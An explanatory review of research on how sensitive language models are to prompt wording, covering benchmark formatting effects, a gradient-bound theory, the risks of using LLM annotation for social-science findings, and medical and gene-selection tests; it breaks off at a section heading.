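Adding two worked examples for each possible answer was the most consistent remedy. It raised accuracy and reduced the spread for both kinds of prompt, especially in instruction-tuned models. The examples show the model the task, the labels and the reply format, so they can supply what a minimal prompt leaves out.

The researchers compared worked examples with a correction called calibration. They gave the model a prompt with the review left blank, recorded how strongly it favoured each label, and adjusted the probabilities so that the blank prompt favoured none of them. Calibration helped almost as much as worked examples, though less consistently. Combining the two added little, which suggests that both methods corrected the same problem.

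However, unclear instructions cannot explain all the early results. Sclar and colleagues' prompts already included an instruction and one or five worked examples, but accuracy still varied greatly with the formatting. Their models were older, and part of that variation may have come from how the answers were marked. Pecher and colleagues rewrote whole prompts instead of changing individual characters, so they did not test whether clear instructions would reduce the effect of a misplaced colon.

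#### Looking for the answer inside the model

A model may compute the correct answer internally but give the labels low probabilities because the prompt contains no request for them. Pecher and colleagues looked for this with a probe for each layer of the model. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the layer's activations, the numbers that the layer passes on to the next. The researchers trained each probe on examples with known answers and tested whether it could find the correct answer to new ones.

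From the middle layers onwards, the probes were quite accurate. Minimal prompts made little difference to their accuracy on the sentiment and news datasets, which fits the idea that the information was present but did not reach the output. But on the multiple-choice questions, minimal prompts made the probes 10% less accurate on average, and their accuracy varied more between prompts. An unclear prompt therefore seems to affect how the model processes the question as well as the form of its reply.

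A probe can succeed even if the model does not use the information it finds. The probes learned from labelled examples and could combine activations in complicated ways, which may explain part of their success. The accuracy of the simpler probes that Pecher and colleagues tried fell below chance in the later layers.

### An explanation from calculus

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain mathematically why equivalent prompts give different probabilities. At each layer, a model represents the end of the prompt as a list of numbers, or vector. Let **h**₀ and **h**₁ be the vectors for two wordings of a question, and let π(*y* | **h**) be the probability of the correct answer *y* as the next word. If the vectors are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, gives

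log π(*y* | **h**₁) − log π(*y* | **h**₀) ≈ ∇log π(*y* | **h**₀) · (**h**₁ − **h**₀)

The gradient, ∇log π, shows how strongly the log probability responds to a small change in each number. The size of the result can be no greater than the length of the gradient multiplied by the distance between the vectors, by a rule called the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|log π(*y* | **h**₁) − log π(*y* | **h**₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(*y* | **h**₀)‖ × ‖**h**₁ − **h**₀‖

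This second line holds only where the approximation does. It predicts that a model will give the answer similar probabilities under two wordings if it represents them by nearly identical vectors, or if the difference between the vectors hardly affects that probability. Otherwise, the probabilities may differ.

A high upper bound allows for sensitivity to rewording but does not prove it. For example, suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the gradient is (0.5, 0). If rewording moves the vector by (3, 0), the log probability rises by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the probability becomes about 4.5 times as high. If rewording moves the vector by (0, 3), the distance and the upper bound of 1.5 are the same, but the probability does not change.

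#### What Liu and Chu measured

Liu and Chu tested 11 small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in 12 templates. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the upper bound from rising. In an image classifier, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they do not group equivalent prompts in this way.

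The comparison is weaker than it looks. For the image classifier, they first rescaled every vector to length 1, so two vectors could never be more than 2 apart. They can't have done this for the language model, because the distance there is 70. If two vectors become ten times as long and the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them also becomes ten times as great, so some of the growth may come from longer vectors rather than a growing difference in direction. The straight-line approximation is also doubtful over such large distances.

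Other results fit the theory better. Liu and Chu compared the bound with an existing measure called PromptSensiScore. For each question, it takes the share of pairs of wordings where the model is right with one and wrong with the other, then averages these shares over all the questions. In the invented table above, four of the six pairs differ in this way on each of questions 2 to 5, so the score is 0.53. Within each model family, models with a higher bound tended to have a higher score.

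They also compared several kinds of prompt changes. Typing errors usually moved the vectors farthest, followed by changes to spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. A typing error can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. The paper's main text and appendix give opposite results on whether replacing words moves the vectors farther than shifting or reordering them.

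To test the cause directly, they ran a model on one prompt and replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer in Alibaba's Qwen1.5-4B had differed between equivalent prompts by 2.49 on average, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the vector a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through reduced the difference to 1.06, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, or a factor of about 2.

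This confirms that differences between the vectors affect the output, but almost any theory of neural networks would predict that. If the researchers had replaced every word's vector, the rest of the calculation would have been identical, leaving no difference in the output. They presumably replaced only the last word's vector. The later the layer at which they did so, the fewer layers remained in which the other words could reintroduce a difference.

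Liu and Chu also found that in most of the models, the template affected the correct answer's logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) more than the question did. This doesn't necessarily affect accuracy. If a template raises the logits of A, B, C and D by the same amount, the model still chooses the same option. The answer also stays the same if the correct option's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.90. The theory is about probabilities, and it doesn't specify how large a change must be to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

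### Tests on newer models

*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors and altered spacing reduced accuracy by several percentage points, even in the largest models tested. Leading commercial models lost about as much accuracy as open ones. GPT-5 had the largest drop, but the researchers ran it with minimal thinking, so it had little chance to work out the intended meaning before answering. Typing errors also differ from rewording because they can make a question harder for people to read too.

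Changing the order of logical rules is a cleaner test, because a computer can prove that the correct answer stays the same. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in a study of how models interpret the word "not". For example, suppose the alarm is on if the override is not on, and the override is on if the alarm is not on. Either one could be on without contradicting these rules. "The alarm is on" therefore counts as true under a standard that requires it to hold in only one consistent account, but not under one that requires it to hold in every account. Under a third standard, its truth cannot be determined.

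The researchers generated much longer sets of rules and used logic programs to find the correct answer under four such standards. Each prompt specified which standard to apply. For the ordering test, they presented each of 160 combinations of a rule set and a standard with the rules in four different orders. This table shows the share of correct answers and the share of the 160 combinations for which a model's answer changed with the order.

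| Model | Correct answers | Groups with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.7% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 94.8% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 68.1% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 55.0% | 67% |
| Llama3-8B | 48.3% | 64% |

The first three are commercial models ("frontier models" in the study), and the other three are open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The open models ran at temperature zero, so the order of the rules probably caused most of the changes. Putting the rules in a different story, such as an audit instead of a sensor alarm, also changed the open models' answers in 23% to 41% of 32 groups.

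The 15% for o4-mini is harder to interpret, because the researchers could not set its temperature and did not repeat any prompt. If o4-mini had made random mistakes in 5.2% of its answers, it would have got all four answers in a group right 81% of the time (0.948⁴). About 19% of the groups would then contain a changed answer, even if the order had no effect. The observed 15% is lower, so it is not evidence that o4-mini was sensitive to order.

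DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the three open models, is still hard to mark. In one of the four conditions, when the correct answer was "cannot be determined", 80% of its written reasoning reached that conclusion, but only 26% ended with the matching letter. It also gave no readable answer to 84 of the 640 prompts. Some of the changes in its answers may therefore reflect how it reported its conclusions rather than what it concluded.

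The near-perfect results of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 show that language models are not inevitably sensitive to order. However, all the rule sets in this test were equally complex, so a model that could solve every problem at that level would show no effect of order, even if order affected its answers to harder problems. In Hua and colleagues' study, results changed most often on the difficult GPQA questions.

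## Text labels that change with the prompt, and the research built on them

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts that nobody else has labelled. They might ask a model whether each of 50,000 tweets supports or opposes a policy, then look for patterns in the labels. This labelling is called annotation, and until recently research assistants or online workers did most of it by hand. If a different prompt would change the labels, it might also change the finding. On a benchmark, researchers can see when a change of wording makes a model's answers worse because there is an answer key, but these texts have none.

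### From a prompt to a p-value

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use the example of British election manifestos. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the Conservative Party takes more right-wing economic positions than Labour. The researcher writes a prompt asking whether a sentence is economically left-wing or right-wing, runs it on every sentence, and compares the two parties with a logistic regression:

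log [P(*y* = 1) / P(*y* = 0)] = α + β*x*

Here *y* is 1 if the model labelled the sentence right-wing, and *x* is 1 for a Conservative sentence and 0 for a Labour one. A positive β means the model labels Conservative sentences right-wing more often than Labour ones. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the parties did not really differ. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

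In this invented example, there are 100 sentences from each party and three sets of labels for them.

| Source of labels | Conservative sentences labelled right-wing | Labour sentences labelled right-wing | β | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 28 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Model, prompt 1 | 40 | 29 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Model, prompt 2 | 30 | 45 | −0.65 | 0.03 |

The labels from Prompt 1 may differ from the human labels on only three of the 200 sentences, but with them the difference between the parties is no longer significant. The labels from Prompt 2 reverse the finding and make Labour look more right-wing, and they could do this while agreeing with the human labels on 171 of the 200 sentences (85.5%).

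The kind of mistake matters as much as the number. If a model mislabelled a random 10% of each party's sentences, the difference would shrink on average from 14 percentage points to 11.2 but keep its direction. Mistakes could reverse it only if they were related to the party. For example, a prompt might lead the model to label every mention of business as right-wing, including Labour's plans to tax it. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes this point with a regression model. If a language model's errors correlate with a variable in the study, the estimate is biased, and the size of the bias depends on which model the researcher chose.

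### How often the conclusions were wrong

Baumann and colleagues collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets and gave them to 18 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each task had five to seven prompts, taken from earlier studies where possible. Of the 199 prompts, 72 were paraphrases that the researchers generated. The models produced 13 million labels, which the researchers used to test 2,361 hypotheses in 1.4 million regressions. They compared each conclusion with the one they got from human labels and counted three kinds of error:

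- A Type I error is a significant difference in the model's labels where the human labels show none.
- A Type II error is a significant difference in the human labels that the model's labels miss.
- A Type S error is a significant difference in both sets of labels, but in opposite directions.

Let φ be a configuration, meaning a choice of model, prompt and settings, and let Φ be the set of all reasonable configurations. *L*(φ) is 1 if the configuration leads to a wrong conclusion and 0 otherwise. The risk is the average of *L*(φ) over Φ, which is the chance that a researcher who picks one reasonable configuration will reach a wrong conclusion. A particular wrong conclusion is feasible if at least one φ in Φ produces it, which means a dishonest researcher could reach it by trying every configuration and reporting only one.

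To calculate the overall risk, Baumann and colleagues gave equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels:

risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2

| Source of labels | Type I | Type II | Type S | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
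| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Conclusions drawn from the models' labels were wrong in about 31% of cases for the best models and 50% for the smallest, which did hardly better than random labels. The risk also varied by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. On one task, a configuration scored 93% for labelling but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40% on average.

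Deliberate manipulation was even easier. By choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, the researcher could have hidden it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a researcher could still have produced a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, and hidden a true difference in 68.1% of cases.

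These seven models had at least 35 configurations for each task, and their Type I error rates averaged about 27%. If the configurations' errors had been independent, at least one configuration would almost always have produced a false positive for each null hypothesis. But 30% of null hypotheses had no false positives, so the configurations must often have been right or wrong together.

### Is the human answer always right?

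In *Language Model Hacking*, a commentary on the study, Card finds the evidence of wide variation convincing but questions how Baumann and colleagues counted errors. They treated the human labels as correct, although a good model may be more reliable than a hurried online worker. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting the texts artificially, for instance by whether they contained a certain word. Few researchers would test such hypotheses, and the word itself could influence the model's label.

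The 0.05 threshold also creates errors. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the study counts this as a wrong conclusion even though the two estimates are nearly the same. When the p-value from human labels was just above 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70%. Card adds that social groups almost always differ at least slightly, so some "false positives" may be real differences that the human-labelled data missed. A cleaner test would split the texts at random, so that there is no true difference to find. Baumann and colleagues included random splits but did not analyse them separately in their main results.

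They removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, and their risk estimates remained largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. But the models date from 2024 and 2025 and could write only 20 tokens per answer, which left no room for a chain of thought. The 31% may therefore be too high for current reasoning models.

The feasibility results are harder to dismiss because if two configurations give significant results in opposite directions, at least one must be wrong, whatever the human labels show. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used models from different companies to measure the same earnings calls, in which executives discuss financial results with investors. Here too, some estimates changed sign or lost significance when the model changed, although those for corporate culture, sentiment and uncertainty were more stable.

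### Why wording is easy to exploit but explains little

Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in risk, which seems to contradict how easy manipulation is. The figure comes from a regression that predicted whether a conclusion would be wrong. All the predictors together explained only 15.4% of the variation. Of that explained portion, whether the human labels showed a significant difference accounted for 56.6%, the task for 20.8%, closeness to the 0.05 threshold for 10.2%, and prompt choices for 0.11%.

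The regression included only two features of a prompt, whether it had worked examples and whether its instructions were detailed or brief. It did not include which paraphrase a researcher used. Labelling accuracy was a separate predictor, so if a better prompt improved accuracy, that benefit would count under accuracy.

Even if the regression had included every paraphrase, it could have found no effect of wording when wording was easy to exploit. Suppose there are ten null hypotheses, and each of five wordings gives a false positive for two of them, with no overlap. Every wording then has a false positive rate of 20%, so knowing which one a researcher used does not help predict an error. But a researcher who tries all five can get a false positive for any of the ten hypotheses.

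The 94.4% comes from choosing among 18 models as well as several prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of wording either. The paper's abstract says that "a handful of prompt paraphrases" is enough to make almost anything significant, but Card suspects that the choice of model was the biggest source of variation.

Results can also vary between research teams when no language model is involved. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policies. Their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and the teams' identifiable decisions explained less than 5% of the differences.

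### Paraphrases, strategies and definitions

How much labels change depends on which part of the prompt changes. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked which of two business models was more likely to succeed from an investor's viewpoint. Restructuring the question's clauses changed the probability of choosing the first business by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms changed it by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Asking from the viewpoint of an environmental activist instead of the startup's founder changed it by 85 points, but that is arguably a different question.

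All of these results come from one pair of business descriptions. Camuffo and colleagues repeated each prompt 20 times, so the shifts were not random variation between runs. But another pair of businesses might give the opposite result, so we can't conclude that clauses generally matter more than synonyms.

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 equivalent prompts for sorting 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a person, a number or a location. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%. The prompts named the six categories, but the examples Liu quotes do not define them, leaving the boundaries between categories unclear.

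Liu measured reliability by the share of texts that two prompts label the same way, averaged over all pairs of prompts. Labels were much more stable when the models rated the truth of 1,200 political statements. Liu concludes that wording matters more for interpretation than for factual knowledge. But Liu's formula for graded labels counts near misses as partial agreement. Two ratings one step apart on a six-step scale count as 80% agreement, so part of the greater stability may come from the formula.

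Larger changes to a prompt can also alter a finding. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three 7-billion-parameter models label 280 tweets about abortion. Human annotators had labeled 67.5% of the tweets as opposing abortion. This table shows the models' estimates of that share.

| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Added text on safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
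| Told to act as a labelling function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Allowed brief reasoning | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

Depending on the prompt, Mistral's estimates ranged from a minority (37.1%) to a majority (53.9%). The prompts used different strategies rather than paraphrasing one another, so this range does not measure sensitivity to equivalent wordings. All 12 estimates were too low, which suggests a bias that none of the prompts removed.

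A model can get the overall percentage right while mislabeling many individual texts. On another set of tweets, Zephyr labeled 43.0% as hate speech, exactly matching the percentage in the human labels. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The two errors canceled out: 0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 = 0.43.

#### Changing the definition

Mamaev and colleagues tested newer models and separated the effect of rewording a definition from the effect of changing its meaning. They took competing definitions of six concepts from published research and paraphrased some of them. Paraphrasing a definition changed between 1.4% and 22.2% of a model's labels, depending on the model and the concept, while switching to a competing definition changed between 2.9% and 61.0%. The highest figure in each range comes from Claude Sonnet 5's labels for fake news. The model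 labelled those texts in batches of up to 50 and often gave a whole batch the same label. Without that case, paraphrasing changed at most 15.2% of labels.

For texts about protests, Claude Sonnet 5 changed 5.0% of its labels when the researchers repeated a prompt, 12.0% when they paraphrased the definition, and 47.1% when they replaced the definition. For assassinations, the figures were 12.2%, 12.1% and 48.6%. Paraphrasing therefore affected assassination labels no more than random variation did, though the researchers repeated only 182 annotations across the two topics.

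Labels should change when the definition does. One text described about a dozen people outside a high school demanding that a school board member resign. One definition of protest requires at least three participants and another at least 50. All three models labeled the text a protest under the first definition but not the second. Depending on the definition, Claude Sonnet 5 labeled between 8.8% and 72.0% of the same set of texts as protests. A researcher who reports only that "a model identified protests" omits the definition, which probably affected the count more than any other choice.

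### Wording effects in people

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on how a question is worded. In an American example from the 1940s, more people said the country should "not allow" speeches against democracy than said it should "forbid" them, although the two mean the same thing. The order of the options also matters, because people may favour the first or the last. Camuffo and colleagues compare prompts to survey questions and recommend testing several wordings of both.

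The comparison has limits. A survey asks for people's own opinions, which may be unsettled until they hear the question. An annotator applies somebody else's rules to a text, so paraphrasing the rules should not change the label. When several people annotate, each also reads the instructions slightly differently, and some of their errors cancel out. A researcher who uses one model and one prompt applies a single reading to every text.

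It is therefore fairer to compare models with people who follow the same annotation rules. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies themselves and had 13 models do the same. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, agreement among people averaged 0.61, and agreement between people and each model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, agreement among people averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

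Texts that divided the human annotators tended to divide the models too. For most models, small changes to the prompt also affected the labels more on texts where the annotators disagreed. Some of the sensitivity to wording therefore comes from texts or rules that leave the correct label unclear. But the three annotators had no training in these tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. A trained team would probably have agreed more often, which would have made the models look worse by comparison.

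Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no relation between human agreement on a task and the risk of wrong conclusions. But they had removed the texts on which people disagreed, so their study was poorly suited to detecting one. They also studied the conclusions drawn from labels rather than the labels themselves. A model could agree with people as often as people agree with one another and still make more mistakes about one party than the other.

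None of these studies gave human annotators paraphrased instructions, so they do not show whether people would have changed fewer labels than the models did.

### Remedies and their costs

Many researchers who use models for annotation do little to check the labels. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on the subject and found that 85 recommended using models, at least under some conditions. Of those, 48 did not address validation. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) also found inconsistent and limited checks in eight leading social science journals.

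The easiest remedy is to write clearer rules. When Nakamura and colleagues revised the instructions for one task, agreement among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too, though two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions. Halterman and Keith, in *What is a protest anyway?*, point out that people ask questions when a category is unclear, while a model may apply it anyway. A researcher who starts with a model may therefore never notice that the definition is incomplete.

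#### Human labels

A researcher can also ignore the model and use a random sample of human labels. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, and 1,000 reduced the overall risk to about 20%. But small samples miss real differences. If 42% of Conservative sentences and 28% of Labour sentences were right-wing, a researcher with 50 labelled sentences from each party would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time. With 500 from each, they would almost certainly find one.

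The people also have to work independently of the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which 350 annotators produced 7,000 annotations, some after seeing a model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make the annotators faster, but the annotators often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Models scored against these labels then appeared more accurate.

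#### Statistical correction

Correction methods combine a large set of model labels with a small random sample of human ones. In the simplest form of one method, design-based supervised learning, the researcher replaces each model label *ŷ* with

*ỹ* = *ŷ* + (*r*/π)(*y* − *ŷ*)

where *y* is the human label, *r* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability of selecting a text for human labelling. For example, suppose a model labels 45% of 10,000 Labour sentences as right-wing. People check a random 100, of which the model labelled 45 right-wing, and give that label to only 28. The average of *ỹ* is then 45% − 17% = 28%.

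This removes the model's bias on average, but the 17-point correction is uncertain because it rests on only 100 sentences. Baumann and colleagues found that correction methods greatly reduced false positives, in one case to the intended 5%. But the methods also increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. Using the human labels alone worked better on average. Card finds this surprising, because the model's labels should add useful information, and suspects that a few unusual cases distorted the average.

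Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) also found that correction made estimates valid but less precise. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, they propose combining labels from several open models before correcting them. This recovered much of the lost precision.

#### Several prompts

Taking the most common label from several prompts reduces the influence of any one wording. In Liu's question-sorting task, a vote among ten prompts raised accuracy by about 9% and reduced the variation in agreement by 90%, but it cost ten times as much. A vote also cannot correct an error that most of the prompts share. In Kotte's abortion task, every combination of model and prompt underestimated opposition.

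Researchers can instead report the results from all reasonable models and prompts, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of model and prompt. Baumann and colleagues favour this approach. Card is more sceptical, because nobody can list every reasonable prompt, and running thousands of them may be expensive.

#### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the method of analysis before collecting the data. It works less well with a model that is already available, because a researcher can secretly try many prompts and then register the one that gave the desired result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the prompt and then running it on the next suitable model to be released, so that researchers cannot tune the prompt to that model beforehand.

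They tested this with 20 models and 11 configurations on two questions with known answers. The first was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, which was about half the time. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the first question and 72.7% for the second. In a study they preregistered, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on the next, Grok 4.20.

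The threshold for a false effect was low. In the calorie task, a model only had to choose the second day in 53 of 100 pairs, which random guessing would achieve about 31% of the time. Some of the original effects may therefore have been chance results that would have disappeared anyway. Researchers using this method also have to wait for a new model to be released, and because that model may be worse at the task, they have to set minimum standards for it in advance.

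## Medical, scientific and moral judgements under changed wording

Researchers have tested whether models' answers to questions in medicine, genetics and ethics change with the wording. Someone who asks a model whether to see a doctor about a rash usually gets one answer to one wording and may have no way to check it, whereas a researcher who has a model label thousands of texts can check a sample of the labels. What the test results mean depends on whether the new wording meant the same as the old one.

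### Replacing the correct answer in a medical exam

MedQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 of its questions and replaced the correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the changed questions and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct in 68 of them. In March and April 2025, six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, prompted to write a chain of thought.

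| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 6 questions |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85% to 93% | 49% to 62% | 18 to 25 |
| Llama 3.3 | 81% | 43% | 26 |

The table groups three models because the article's text and its own table disagree about which score belongs to which.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the patient's condition is the same. On this view, a drop suggests that the model was matching familiar patterns.

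However, the new version sets a different task, even though it describes the same patient. A test-taker can answer the original question by recognising the best option while remaining unsure about the others, but the new version requires them to reject every other option. Suppose a question has four options and someone correctly rejects each wrong one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. They would choose "None of the other answers" 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time. DeepSeek-R1's 84% would correspond to rejecting each wrong option about 94% of the time.

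Exam questions also often ask for the best next step, and the second-best step can look acceptable once the best one is removed. This may be why 32 of the 100 changed questions were left out of the test. Nobody gave the remaining 68 questions to doctors or medical students, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen.

DeepSeek-R1's loss is small enough that chance might explain it. Bedi and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose result changed. If six questions went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, the exact p-value is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 0.03. If seven went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right, it is 0.07. The published confidence intervals don't settle this. Their end points are all multiples of 1/74, so they seem to come from a set of 74 questions instead of 68.

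The other losses are too large to be chance. They matter in practice whatever their cause, because a doctor has to notice when the right diagnosis is not on the list. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with current models. A more recent study by Marc Succi and colleagues tested a related skill without changing any wording. According to Technology Networks, all 21 models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they were consistently poor at listing possible diagnoses earlier on.

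### Tone and typing errors in patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed how patients wrote without changing the medical facts. They used 61 messages from fictional cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. A small language model rewrote each message in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone uncertain or making the tone "colorful". A simple program made five more versions, with exclamation marks, typing errors, extra spaces, all capitals or all lower case.

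One patient originally reported developing a rash over the past few days. The uncertain version began "I think I've developed a rash", and the colorful version began "Oh god".

The researchers sent every version to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. An LLM judge recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or have something such as a test. The models chose their words partly at random, so some advice would have changed even without a rewrite. The researchers sent the original messages again to measure this variation, and subtracted it from the results.

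This table shows the remaining effect on advice about managing at home, in percentage points. The last column covers only messages for which the researchers had a clinician's judgement.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
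| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Advice about visiting a clinician changed less. A colorful tone changed it by 5.4 points, lower case by 1.3 and extra spaces by 0.9.

#### Did the messages still mean the same?

A doctor can learn something from a patient's tone, although Gourabathina and colleagues describe all nine changes as preserving the meaning. "I think I've developed a rash" is weaker evidence of a rash than "I've developed a rash", and "Oh god" suggests the patient is frightened or in pain. With an uncertain tone, only 3.0 of the 9.8 points were changes towards managing at home. If both columns are shares of the same messages, as the definitions imply, the other 6.8 points were changes towards more care. A cautious doctor might also want to see a patient who can't describe the symptoms clearly.

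Gender can matter too. The researchers removed conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, but in one of the remaining Reddit posts, a 55-year-old woman asked when an irregular heartbeat requires medicine to prevent strokes. A widely used score for that decision adds a point for being female.

Putting the prompt in lower case is the cleanest test, because missing capitals are unlikely to give a doctor any useful information. It had one of the smallest effects on how often the advice changed, but nearly all of that effect was towards less care, and most of that shift was wrong. Overall accuracy did not change, so other answers must have improved by about as much. Gourabathina and colleagues say they set out to show that answers change, not that any particular change to the prompt reliably makes them worse.

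They also tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, most of them from exams. They presented each case as a written summary or as a conversation between two copies of GPT-4 playing patient and doctor. Each of seven changes lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points in both formats. In the written summaries, putting everything in lower case lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, as did swapping the patient's gender. Such similar drops are surprising if each change confuses the models in a different way, and the paper doesn't explain them.

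The four models are old (GPT-4 dates from 2023), and no doctors answered the rewritten messages. A separate study in NEJM AI compared models with doctors, but on other biases. Petrova (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that the biases in the models' recommendations were in many cases larger than those of practising doctors.

### Two prompts for choosing genes

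Biologists look for genes that behave differently in a tumour by comparing the activity of thousands of genes in two groups of samples. A statistical program gives each gene an effect size, which measures how much its activity differs between the groups, and an adjusted p-value, which accounts for the large number of genes tested. The biologists then choose a few genes to study further.

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 data on 127 borderline genes from a lung cancer study and asked them to pick the 20 most likely to be real findings. Riasat ran each prompt ten times at temperature zero. The lists hardly varied between runs of the same prompt, but they varied more between similar prompts.

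To compare two lists, Riasat used the Jaccard index, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

For example, the lists {a, b, c, d} and {c, d, e, f} share two of their six distinct genes, so J is 2/6, or 0.33, even though each list shares half its genes with the other. Two lists of 20 that share *k* genes contain 40 − *k* distinct genes, so J = *k*/(40 − *k*). Solving for *k* converts the published values back into numbers of shared genes.

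| Model | Jaccard index between the two prompts | Shared genes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 of 20 |

Two random selections of 20 genes from the 127 would share about three on average (20 × 20/127), so Gemini's two lists overlapped no more than would be expected by chance.

#### Why repeating the prompt reveals nothing

At temperature zero, a model given the same prompt produces nearly the same list of genes every time. Running the prompt ten times can measure only random variation. If a feature of the wording determines which genes the model picks, it affects all ten lists in the same way. A biologist who saw ten identical lists might reasonably conclude that the choice was robust, and would need to try a second wording to discover that it wasn't.

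#### The prompts asked for different things

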